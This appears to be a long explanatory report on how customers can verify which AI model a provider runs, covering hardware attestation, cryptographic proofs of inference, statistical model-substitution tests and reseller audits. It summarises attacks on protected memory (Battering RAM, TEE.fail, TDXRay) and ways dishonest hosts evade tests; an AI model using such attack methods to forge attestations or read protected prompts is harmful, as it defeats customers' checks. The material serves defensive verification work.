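Attestation depends on *hashing*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, even for the 810 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B. If a host stored the model at 8 bits or changed a single parameter, the fingerprint would be completely different.

A request from the shop to an attested service would work like this:

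1. The processor holds a secret signing key. A chain of certificates links the key to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting fingerprint is the *measurement*.
3. The software inside the environment hashes the model file. It also creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private, and the private key never leaves the environment.
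4. The shop's application sends a random number that it has not used before. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
5. The application checks the report.
6. If everything matches, the application encrypts the shopper's message so that only the software in that environment can read it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the fifth step. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must equal a reference value that the customer trusts, and the random number must be fresh. Without a fresh random number, a host could save a valid report and send it again after changing the software.

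The processor measures only the first software to load, so each stage has to check the next. In a test service that Cai and colleagues built, the measurement covers the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. The start-up program checks the disk, and the inference program on the disk can then check the model file. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the attested software contains the expected fingerprints of the model's files and loads only files that match.

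From these steps, the shop learns which model the machine loaded. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also ties the model to each answer. Its software hashes the model once at startup, and the hardware signs a record linking that hash to the input, the system prompt and the output. If a shopper later disputed what the assistant had promised about a refund, the shop could use the record as evidence.

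### Protecting graphics processors

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor is not enough. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected environment to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), like AMD's SEV-SNP, keep the host's operating system out of a virtual machine's memory. Data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU, and between GPUs if the model needs several.

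The GPU supplies its own attestation report and releases the session keys only after every check in the chain succeeds. The shop therefore relies on two manufacturers, Intel and NVIDIA, instead of its host.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known service of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

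The user's device checks the attestation automatically. According to Apple's 2024 description, which a user copied to the ComputerBase forum, the device encrypts the key to its request only for machines whose measurements match a software release in a public log. To send one person's requests to altered software, Apple would therefore have to publish the altered version first, where researchers could find it.

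Outsiders can inspect much of the system, but not all of it. Apple says it will publish all the program files for the Google Cloud version, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. For the original version, AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple released the source code of some key components, including the code that creates and checks attestations, under a limited licence. For components without released source code, a researcher can confirm that a machine runs the published program but has to reverse-engineer the program to learn what it does. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

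Apple also publishes an audit report, *SOC 3* (2026), involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young. It covers controls from May 2025 to April 2026 over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute. That period ended before Apple announced the Google Cloud version. In June, Apple said this version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users had less protection than the final design is meant to provide.

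### Protected machines for other customers

Private Cloud Compute runs Apple's own features. A business that wants similar protection for its own application can rent a protected machine from Google Cloud and install an open-weight model on it. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one of these machines with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The furniture shop could inspect everything it installed on such a machine and calculate the expected measurement itself, but it would also have to maintain the model software. The GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama-3.1-405B would not fit even at 8 bits per parameter.

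Some companies sell a finished model service with attestation. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey from May, names Tinfoil as one that ties a model's weights (its parameters) to the measurement of the protected environment. Such a service is closer to what the shop needs because the provider still runs it.

| Service | Who checks the report | What outsiders can inspect | What they still have to trust |
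|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Published program files, the public log, some source code, live machines in research mode | The chip makers, and Apple's decisions about which software to approve |
| Google Cloud protected machine | The customer who rents it | All the software that the customer installs | The chip makers, and Google's physical security |
| Test service built by Cai and colleagues | Anyone who uses it | The start-up files, the inference program and the model's fingerprint | The chip makers and, if the model is secret, what its fingerprint stands for |

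*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argued in May that attested AI at commercial scale would require a key management system that did not yet exist. Apple's announcement a month later shows that a very large company can build one for its own products. A small host can't easily do the same because, unlike Apple, it doesn't control the software on the devices that check the attestation reports.

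### How much speed does protection cost?

Early measurements suggested that protection had a fairly small effect on speed. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one H100. Protection cut output by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. For a single request, the wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds, a difference a user would not notice.

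Newer studies report both smaller and much larger losses.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss of output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B | 15.4% with one request, 2.9% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
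| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5-397B | 11.1% with short prompts, 1.9% with very long ones |

Much of the difference comes from the software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU computes almost as fast in confidential mode, but each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of output, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a further delay that bundling can't remove.

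A provider that loses 15% of its output needs about 18% more machines to handle the same traffic (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Wang and colleagues at Mozilla advise setting aside 15% to 25% extra capacity at first. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that a provider with good engineers can cut the loss to a few per cent, though they work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low figures. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues had even switched off Secure Boot, a feature that checks software as a machine starts. Still, on these figures, cost is a weak excuse for a large provider not to offer attestation.

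### Proof without trusting a chip

A provider can use mathematics to give evidence about a model's computation without special hardware. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's prompt, so the customer doesn't have to trust Intel, NVIDIA or the owner of the machine.

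Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main technique, *sumcheck*, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. Sumcheck lets a customer verify such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the customer sends a random challenge, the provider replies with a small formula, and the problem halves in size. A sum of 2²⁰ terms, about a million, therefore takes 20 rounds. A provider that started from a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For steps that are not simple sums, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

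Creating these proofs takes a lot of computation, but proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, Solberg proved a pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (*Sable*, 2026). Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that works on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Xia and colleagues list another system, from the company Attestable.

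| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | One H100 | 111 |

The systems prove somewhat different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only that one token is the model's most likely next token after a given text. However, FlashProve keeps the model's parameters secret, while Sable would reveal them over about 20,000 proofs and so suits only open-weight models.

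A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, compared with roughly 0.15 cents for the answer. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Protected hardware makes an answer only about 1.6 times as expensive, even in the worst result in the table above.

The shop could save money by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Suppose the host cheats on 5% of answers and the shop checks 100 of its 10,000 requests. The chance that the host cheated on none of the checked answers is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the shop would almost certainly catch the host. The host would have to sign all its answers before learning which ones the shop would check. Even so, proving one request in a hundred would add 41% to 50% to the total cost of computation.

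Exact proofs also require a slightly different model. Ordinary GPU arithmetic can give different results depending on which other requests the machine is processing, so there is no single correct result to prove. Solberg replaced this arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. The converted Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A business that required such a proof would therefore be buying a quantised model, though one openly advertised as quantised.

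Researchers have found much faster methods that rest on less certain assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a few of them for inspection, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model, Llama-2-7B. The method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different internal values, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

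These proofs can replace attestation as evidence of integrity, but they don't keep the shopper's message confidential, because the provider has to read the prompt to compute the answer.

### Attacks on protected memory

A server's memory chips sit outside its processor, so the processor encrypts the data it stores there. In 2025 several research groups defeated this protection by inserting a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. The board used in Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, cost less than 50 euros. It manipulated the signals to memory and gave the researchers access to protected data on Intel and AMD servers.

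The TEE.fail attack followed in October 2025, using equipment costing less than $1,000, and worked on newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processors in these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data always produces the same scrambled result. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. The researchers used this to recover an Intel attestation key, with which they could sign false reports about unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and fooled an application for using a language model.

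If the furniture shop's host did this, all three of the shop's checks would succeed. The host could still read every message and run any model it liked.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a host can recover prompts from a machine protected by Intel TDX without extra hardware or decrypting its memory. Their attack, TDXRay, uses a *side channel*, an unintended signal that reveals protected information. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The host can work out the text by observing which parts of the table the program uses. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports over 90% similarity between the recovered and original prompts. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel server processors the researchers tested. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor.

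TDXRay is easier to defend against than the physical attacks. It reveals prompts but does not forge attestations. A provider can replace the tokenizer with one whose memory use doesn't depend on the text. Hornetz and colleagues built one for Llama 3.2 and found the slowdown acceptable. A customer could then use the measurement to confirm that the provider had installed the safer version. Changing how a processor encrypts memory is much harder. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't make this change to existing processors with an update.

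### When the attacker owns the machine

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside what their products protect against. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when an attacker has physical access. It therefore did not plan to register Battering RAM as a vulnerability, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Intel advises customers to understand how well a machine's owner protects it physically.

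This reply is reasonable if the shop fears a hacker in another country or another customer on the same server, since neither can open the machine. But attestation was supposed to mean that the shop didn't have to trust the operator. TEE.fail requires opening the machine and controlling the host's operating system, and the operator can do both at any time.

How much this matters depends on who owns the hardware. A small host with its own servers has physical access to them and may save money by serving a cheaper model, so a valid report from that host is weak evidence that it ran the model it promised. Attestation would still make cheating harder, because the host would have to open a server, steal a key and forge reports instead of just changing a setting. It would also be difficult to explain those steps as a mistake.

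If the same host rents protected machines from Google, it can't reach the memory chips without help from someone at Google. The report is then good evidence about the host, and the shop has to trust Google only for physical security. When a large cloud company runs both the machines and the model, the shop depends on that company's internal controls. KU Leuven says physical access could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

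Good physical security at one data centre isn't enough, because a key stolen from one processor can sign false reports about software on any other machine. The customer also has to check which processor signed. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. Apple goes further by keeping a permanent record of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service and, for components that could leak users' data, requiring attestation based on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who stole an Intel key would also have to defeat another company's protection.

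These measures work, but they still require some of the trust that attestation was supposed to remove. Someone has to keep the list of approved machines and guard the buildings, and large cloud companies are best placed to do both. The shop still has to trust the people who can physically open the server, though it no longer has to trust everyone who can log in to it.

### What a valid report does not prove

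Even if nobody has attacked the hardware, a valid report doesn't show that the model is any good. The furniture shop's assistant could promise a refund against the shop's policy while running the right file on the right software. *PAL*M* (2026) tries to extend attestation to properties of a model and its training data. That could show that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model, but customers would still have to decide whether the test was useful.

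A secret model is harder to verify. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its fingerprint, but a secret model's advertised name is, as Cai and colleagues explain, only an alias for whatever fingerprint the provider publishes. The provider could publish the fingerprint of a quantised copy on the first day, and every later report would match. The shop would learn that the model had not changed since then, which is useful, but not that it was the advertised model. An independent auditor with access to the original file could confirm the fingerprint. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* similarly warns that attestation does not protect customers from a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

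The measured software may also contain mistakes. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* describes a flaw that allowed unauthorised changes to files. The flaw was in a program that runs when one of Apple's machines starts, and Apple has fixed it. A measurement identifies software as it loads, so the report can still look normal if an attacker exploits a flaw afterwards.

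Another gap is hidden instructions, which the proposal for signed answers in *AEX* explicitly does not rule out. A hardware report can help if the hardware signs a record that includes the system prompt, but not if the provider adds text before the request enters the protected environment. The shop therefore has to encrypt its request all the way to that environment, and any router that needs to read the request would need its own protection.

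Attestation can also make it harder for a provider to stop misuse. Apple requires Private Cloud Compute to process requests without retaining them, which rules out a retention period like Anthropic's. A provider could run its safety filters inside the protected environment, and customers could use the measurement to check the filter software. But an employee investigating a suspicious account could read only the conversations that the software flagged and released, and customers would have to decide whether to accept that exception.

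## Can customers tell whether they got the model they paid for?

A furniture shop pays a host for an open-weight model at full precision. It asks its assistant twice how long refunds take, and the replies are "within five working days" and "about a week". The shop can't tell from either reply which model wrote it, because the wording is partly random and two models can produce the same sentence.

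Models differ in how often they give each answer. If the shop asked the same question a thousand times, the genuine model might mention five working days in 600 replies and a cheaper substitute in 450. This pattern of frequencies is called a *distribution*. To detect model substitution, the shop can collect answers from the host and from a source it trusts to run the genuine model, then test whether the two sets have the same distribution.

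Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest hosts that fail it, which researchers usually set at 5% or 1%. *Power* is the share of substitutions it detects. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 5% is useless, because honest and dishonest hosts fail it equally often.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers position by position. For any two answers to the same prompt, a score *k* counts the positions where both have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

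D(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here P is the distribution of the trusted model's answers and Q is the distribution of the host's. The answers p and p′ are drawn separately from P, q and q′ are drawn separately from Q, and E means the average. The distance is the average agreement among the trusted model's answers, plus the average agreement among the host's answers, minus twice the average agreement between the two groups. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

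Suppose each answer is a single word, and the genuine model completes "Your refund will arrive within five" with "working" 60% of the time, "days" 30% and "business" 10%. Two of its answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A quantised copy might produce the same words 58%, 31% and 11% of the time. Two of the copy's answers would then match with probability 0.4446, and an answer from each model would match with probability 0.452, so the distance between the models is 0.46 + 0.4446 − 2 × 0.452 = 0.0006. A different model that produced the words 30%, 60% and 10% of the time would be at a distance of 0.18, 300 times as far. Customers can therefore detect a substituted model much more easily than a quantised one.

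Real samples never give a distance of exactly zero, even when the host is honest. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the shop can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the host fails the test.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, but its power varied widely. The test is weaker when it compares characters instead of tokens, which is the only option for customers who receive only text. When comparing characters, it always caught a version of Llama-3.1-8B stored at 4 bits per number but caught an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

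### A survey of hosts in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each of which is one model offered by one host. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine hosts. Eleven failed because the distribution of their answers differed from that of the model Meta had published. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.

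A failure didn't mean that the host had swapped the model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers also varied less than they should have, which a changed sampling setting could explain. A pass didn't prove full precision either, because Together had said it used quantisation. The results are more than two years old, so they are no guide to what these hosts serve today. They show that hosts could provide noticeably different services under the same model name, and that a customer could find this out for less than a dollar per test.

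### Asking each question only once

The first test sends the host ten copies of the same prompt, which looks suspicious. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each question only once. The customer runs the genuine model on its own machine and can generate as many comparison answers there as it likes.

The shop would get one answer from the host and 100 from its own copy, then score how unusual each answer is for the genuine model. At each step, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer whose tokens ranked first, first and third scores (0 + 0 + 1.10) ÷ 3 = 0.37.

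Next, the shop finds where the host's answer falls among its own 100. If 54 of them score lower and two tie with it, the shop splits the tie with a random number, say 0.5, and gets (54 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 100 = 0.55. It repeats this for other questions. If the host runs the genuine model, the results should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to use words that the genuine model ranks lower, so its results skew towards 1.

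The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the results are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest result. With five questions, perfectly even results would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Host | Results in order | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the genuine model | 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.72, 0.88 | 0.018 |
| Runs a substitute | 0.55, 0.70, 0.82, 0.91, 0.97 | 0.531 |

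For five questions, an honest host would exceed about 0.44 only 5% of the time, so the second host fails.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with an earlier one, using 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations. They scored each test by its average power as the share of swapped requests rose from 0 to 100%. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, their test scored 0.39 and the earlier one 0.21. Against the 8-bit version, both scored about 0.05, no better than raising alarms at random.

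The new rank-based test was also less sensitive to a trivial difference in formatting. One host left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. The earlier test compares characters by position, so one missing space shifts everything after it, and the host failed every time. When the researchers put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test reported a difference in only 19% of trials even with the space missing.

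### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A customer can't run a secret model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude on its own machine, but it can ask a reseller and the developer's official service the same questions and compare the answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions that make this comparison informative. Most models give the correct year for the end of the Second World War, so that question does little to distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, the official model gives a different answer each time. The useful questions fall in between: the official model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. For example, a model might always give 1887 as the opening year of a small railway station that really opened in 1891.

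The method dates from May 2026 and has three stages. First, the customer asks the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and keeps those the model repeats when the wording or settings change. The customer then asks the official model the kept questions again to measure how often it contradicts itself. Finally, the customer sends the same questions to the reseller and counts mismatches.

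For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 1.6% of them, or about five. Because that count could be low by chance, they assume a mismatch rate of about 4.1%, the upper end of a 99% confidence bound. A service with that rate would produce 20 or more mismatches less than 5% of the time, so a reseller fails if it has 20 or more.

In tests on 16 models, the method caught all 155 cases where a model was swapped for one that was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. The researchers added newer models in September. Once the questions were ready, even a test of GPT-6 Astra cost only about $0.67.

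They also gave honest services different instructions and settings, such as a customer-support role, and repeated the comparison. Their own method still raised no false alarms in 30 trials, but the test by Gao and colleagues raised 29. That test checks whether two distributions of answers are equal, and it should detect instructions to act as a support agent because they do change the distribution. But the customer wants to know whether the model has changed, and for that purpose these detections are false alarms.

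Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Seven endpoints failed, two of them narrowly, and six of the seven offered Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive version failed on one.

### What each test needs

These three tests need only the model's text output. If the host also returns log-probabilities, the shop can compare them directly with those it gets by running the genuine model on its own machine. Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software method, though differences in processors and serving software also change the log-probabilities slightly.

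| Method | What the customer compares the host with | What the host must return | Can it check a secret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance test (Gao and colleagues) | The genuine model on its own machine, or an official service | Text | Yes, through the official service |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | The genuine model on its own machine | Text | No |
| Knowledge-boundary questions (Fang and colleagues) | An official service | Text | Yes |
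| Log-probability comparison | The genuine model on its own machine | Text and log-probabilities | No |

The furniture shop uses an open-weight model, so it can run all four tests if it can rent a large enough machine for an afternoon. A customer of Claude or GPT depends on the official service, so it can't use these tests to check the developer. The customer can only save some answers and test later whether the service has changed.

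An assistant's choice of tools can also help identify the model behind it. *AgentProv* (2026) tests which tool a model chooses in a given situation, for instance whether it looks up the order first or issues the refund straight away. The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tried. The paper argues that ordinary text is becoming a less reliable way to identify the models behind such assistants and can lead customers to accuse honest providers.

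### Swapping only some of the requests

A host can make detection much harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it swaps a share *e* of them at random, so that its answers follow the mixture Q = (1 − e)P + eS, where S is the cheaper model. The distance D is the square of a difference between two averages. Only the swapped requests contribute to that difference, so it shrinks to *e* times its full size, and its square shrinks to e²:

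D(P, Q) = e² × D(P, S)

In the one-word example, the different model was at a distance of 0.18. If the host used it for 10% of requests, the frequencies would be 57%, 33% and 10%, and the distance would be 0.0018, a hundredth as large. The random error in the measured distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The customer therefore needs about 100 times as many answers to detect the smaller distance just as clearly, or about 1/e² times as many if the host uses the different model for a fraction e of requests.

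| Share of requests swapped | Answers needed, relative to a full swap | If 250 answers reveal a full swap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 50% | 4 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 6,250 |
| 10% | 100 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,500,000 |

The same rule applies to the rank-based test. Zhu and colleagues proved that the number of questions it needs is inversely proportional to a squared distance, which random swapping also scales by e².

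The host's savings shrink too, but only in proportion to *e*. A host that swaps 10% of requests instead of all of them keeps a tenth of the savings, while detecting the swap takes a hundred times as many test requests. A small customer can't afford 25,000 test requests a month, but an auditor working for many customers could.

The rule assumes that the test relies on averages. If single answers can reveal the substitute, far fewer are needed. In the ideal case, where every answer from the cheaper model is recognisable, 30 requests would catch a 10% swap with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to approach this case by looking for individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A legitimate change in settings tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute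 produces isolated unusual ones. Competing tests that also allowed for legitimate changes had no power to detect a 10% swap with 200 requests.

Fang and colleagues detected 95% of partial swaps once the host was sending 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model instead, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar quality. They calculated this by replaying saved answers, choosing the model at random once for each group of up to ten questions.

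*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for directly estimating the share of requests answered by a different model. The estimate was 0.04 when the same model ran at a slightly different temperature and 0.53 when a different model answered every request. The method is designed to give a lower bound, so an estimate of 0.53 doesn't mean that a different model answered only about half the requests.

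### Hosts that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues tested several detection methods against a dishonest host. Quantisation alone defeated most of them. Programs trained to recognise the writing style of different models were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing a full-precision model from its 8-bit copy, the same as guessing. Asking the model for its name was no better, since both versions give the same name and a hidden instruction can make the model give a false one.

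Standard benchmarks don't reliably reveal quantisation either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge at full precision and 77.8% in its 8-bit version. That loss would hardly matter to a shop using the model to answer questions about refunds, though the shop still wouldn't be getting the model it paid for. The loss can be larger for smaller models and harder tasks. Llama-3-8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

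Swapping the model on a random share of requests also evaded detection. When the host sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, the power of the distance test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The 1/e² rule predicts this, because detecting a 20% swap takes 25 times as many answers as detecting a full swap, and the researchers didn't collect more.

A host can also recognise a test and behave honestly only while it lasts. It might keep a list of well-known exam questions, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to the cheap one. Its published scores would then show nothing wrong. Testers can respond by using questions that resemble ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues use real users' questions, and Fang and colleagues generate new ones and have another model reword them. Neither group claims its method works against a host that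 recognises every test question. A shop could make the test even harder to recognise by comparing answers to its own shoppers' questions, if it is allowed to send their data to the second service.

### An audit of unauthorised resellers

Zhang and colleagues report the most detailed field test so far in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 unauthorised resellers and, between September and December 2025, audited in depth three chosen for their popularity and range of models. They tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller, 24 endpoints in all, and compared them with the developers' official services.

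The largest gaps in accuracy were too big to be due to chance. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her case. The official service returned the right answer in all three attempts, while all three resellers returned the same wrong one every time. On legal questions, accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers than through the official service.

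The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

| Reseller | Endpoints tested | Endpoints matching another model | Average loss of accuracy in maths and science | Average loss in medicine and law |
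|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 9.8 points | 17.0 points |
| E | 8 | 2 | 2.6 points | 15.7 points |
| H | 8 | 4 | 6.5 points | 14.8 points |

The 45.83% is a share of endpoints, not of resellers. All three audited resellers had at least two failures, and nobody tested the models sold by the other 14. Three popular resellers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole market, and the researchers don't try to.

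The number of failures is also uncertain, because it depends on how often LLMmap makes mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six endpoints whose models they knew, its false-alarm rate was 3%, at which fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail. When Fang and colleagues tested it on 16 honest endpoints, it raised five false alarms, a rate at which seven or eight of 24 would fail. The rate in this audit was probably closer to 3%, since LLMmap correctly identified all eight official services, but several of the 11 failures may still be mistakes.

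Some of the matches are odd. Four of the 11 pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution unlikely to save the reseller money. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 points. A model with nine billion parameters should have done far worse. Those resellers were probably using neither the official GPT-5 service nor GLM-4-9B.

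Conversely, Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model at all three resellers, even though its score on the medical exam fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Customers would then be getting the model they were promised, but not the service they expected. A customer who cares about medical answers should test those as well as the model's identity.

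Price did not predict quality in this audit, though the sample was small. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for an endpoint that matched a different model. Some sellers outside the audit now display verification badges for their models, but Zhang and colleagues describe compliance claims in this market as unverifiable.

The audit also matters for safety research. In one test with disguised harmful requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

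### When the provider makes a mistake

A difference in answers can have an innocent cause, even at the developer's own service. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread requests across its machines made it worse, and it peaked at 16% two days later. The second bug, a wrong setting on one type of processor, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

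The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the code sometimes dropped the best one. While correcting this, Anthropic removed an older workaround and exposed another fault. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

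Customers would have struggled to detect the first bug with a statistical test. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a test that normally needs 250 answers would have needed almost four million, because the 1/e² rule multiplies the number by about 15,600. Even at 16% of requests, the test would have needed nearly 10,000. These figures assume that the affected requests were spread evenly, but once a wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. One customer might therefore have found the problem easily while another, testing the same model on the same day, found nothing.

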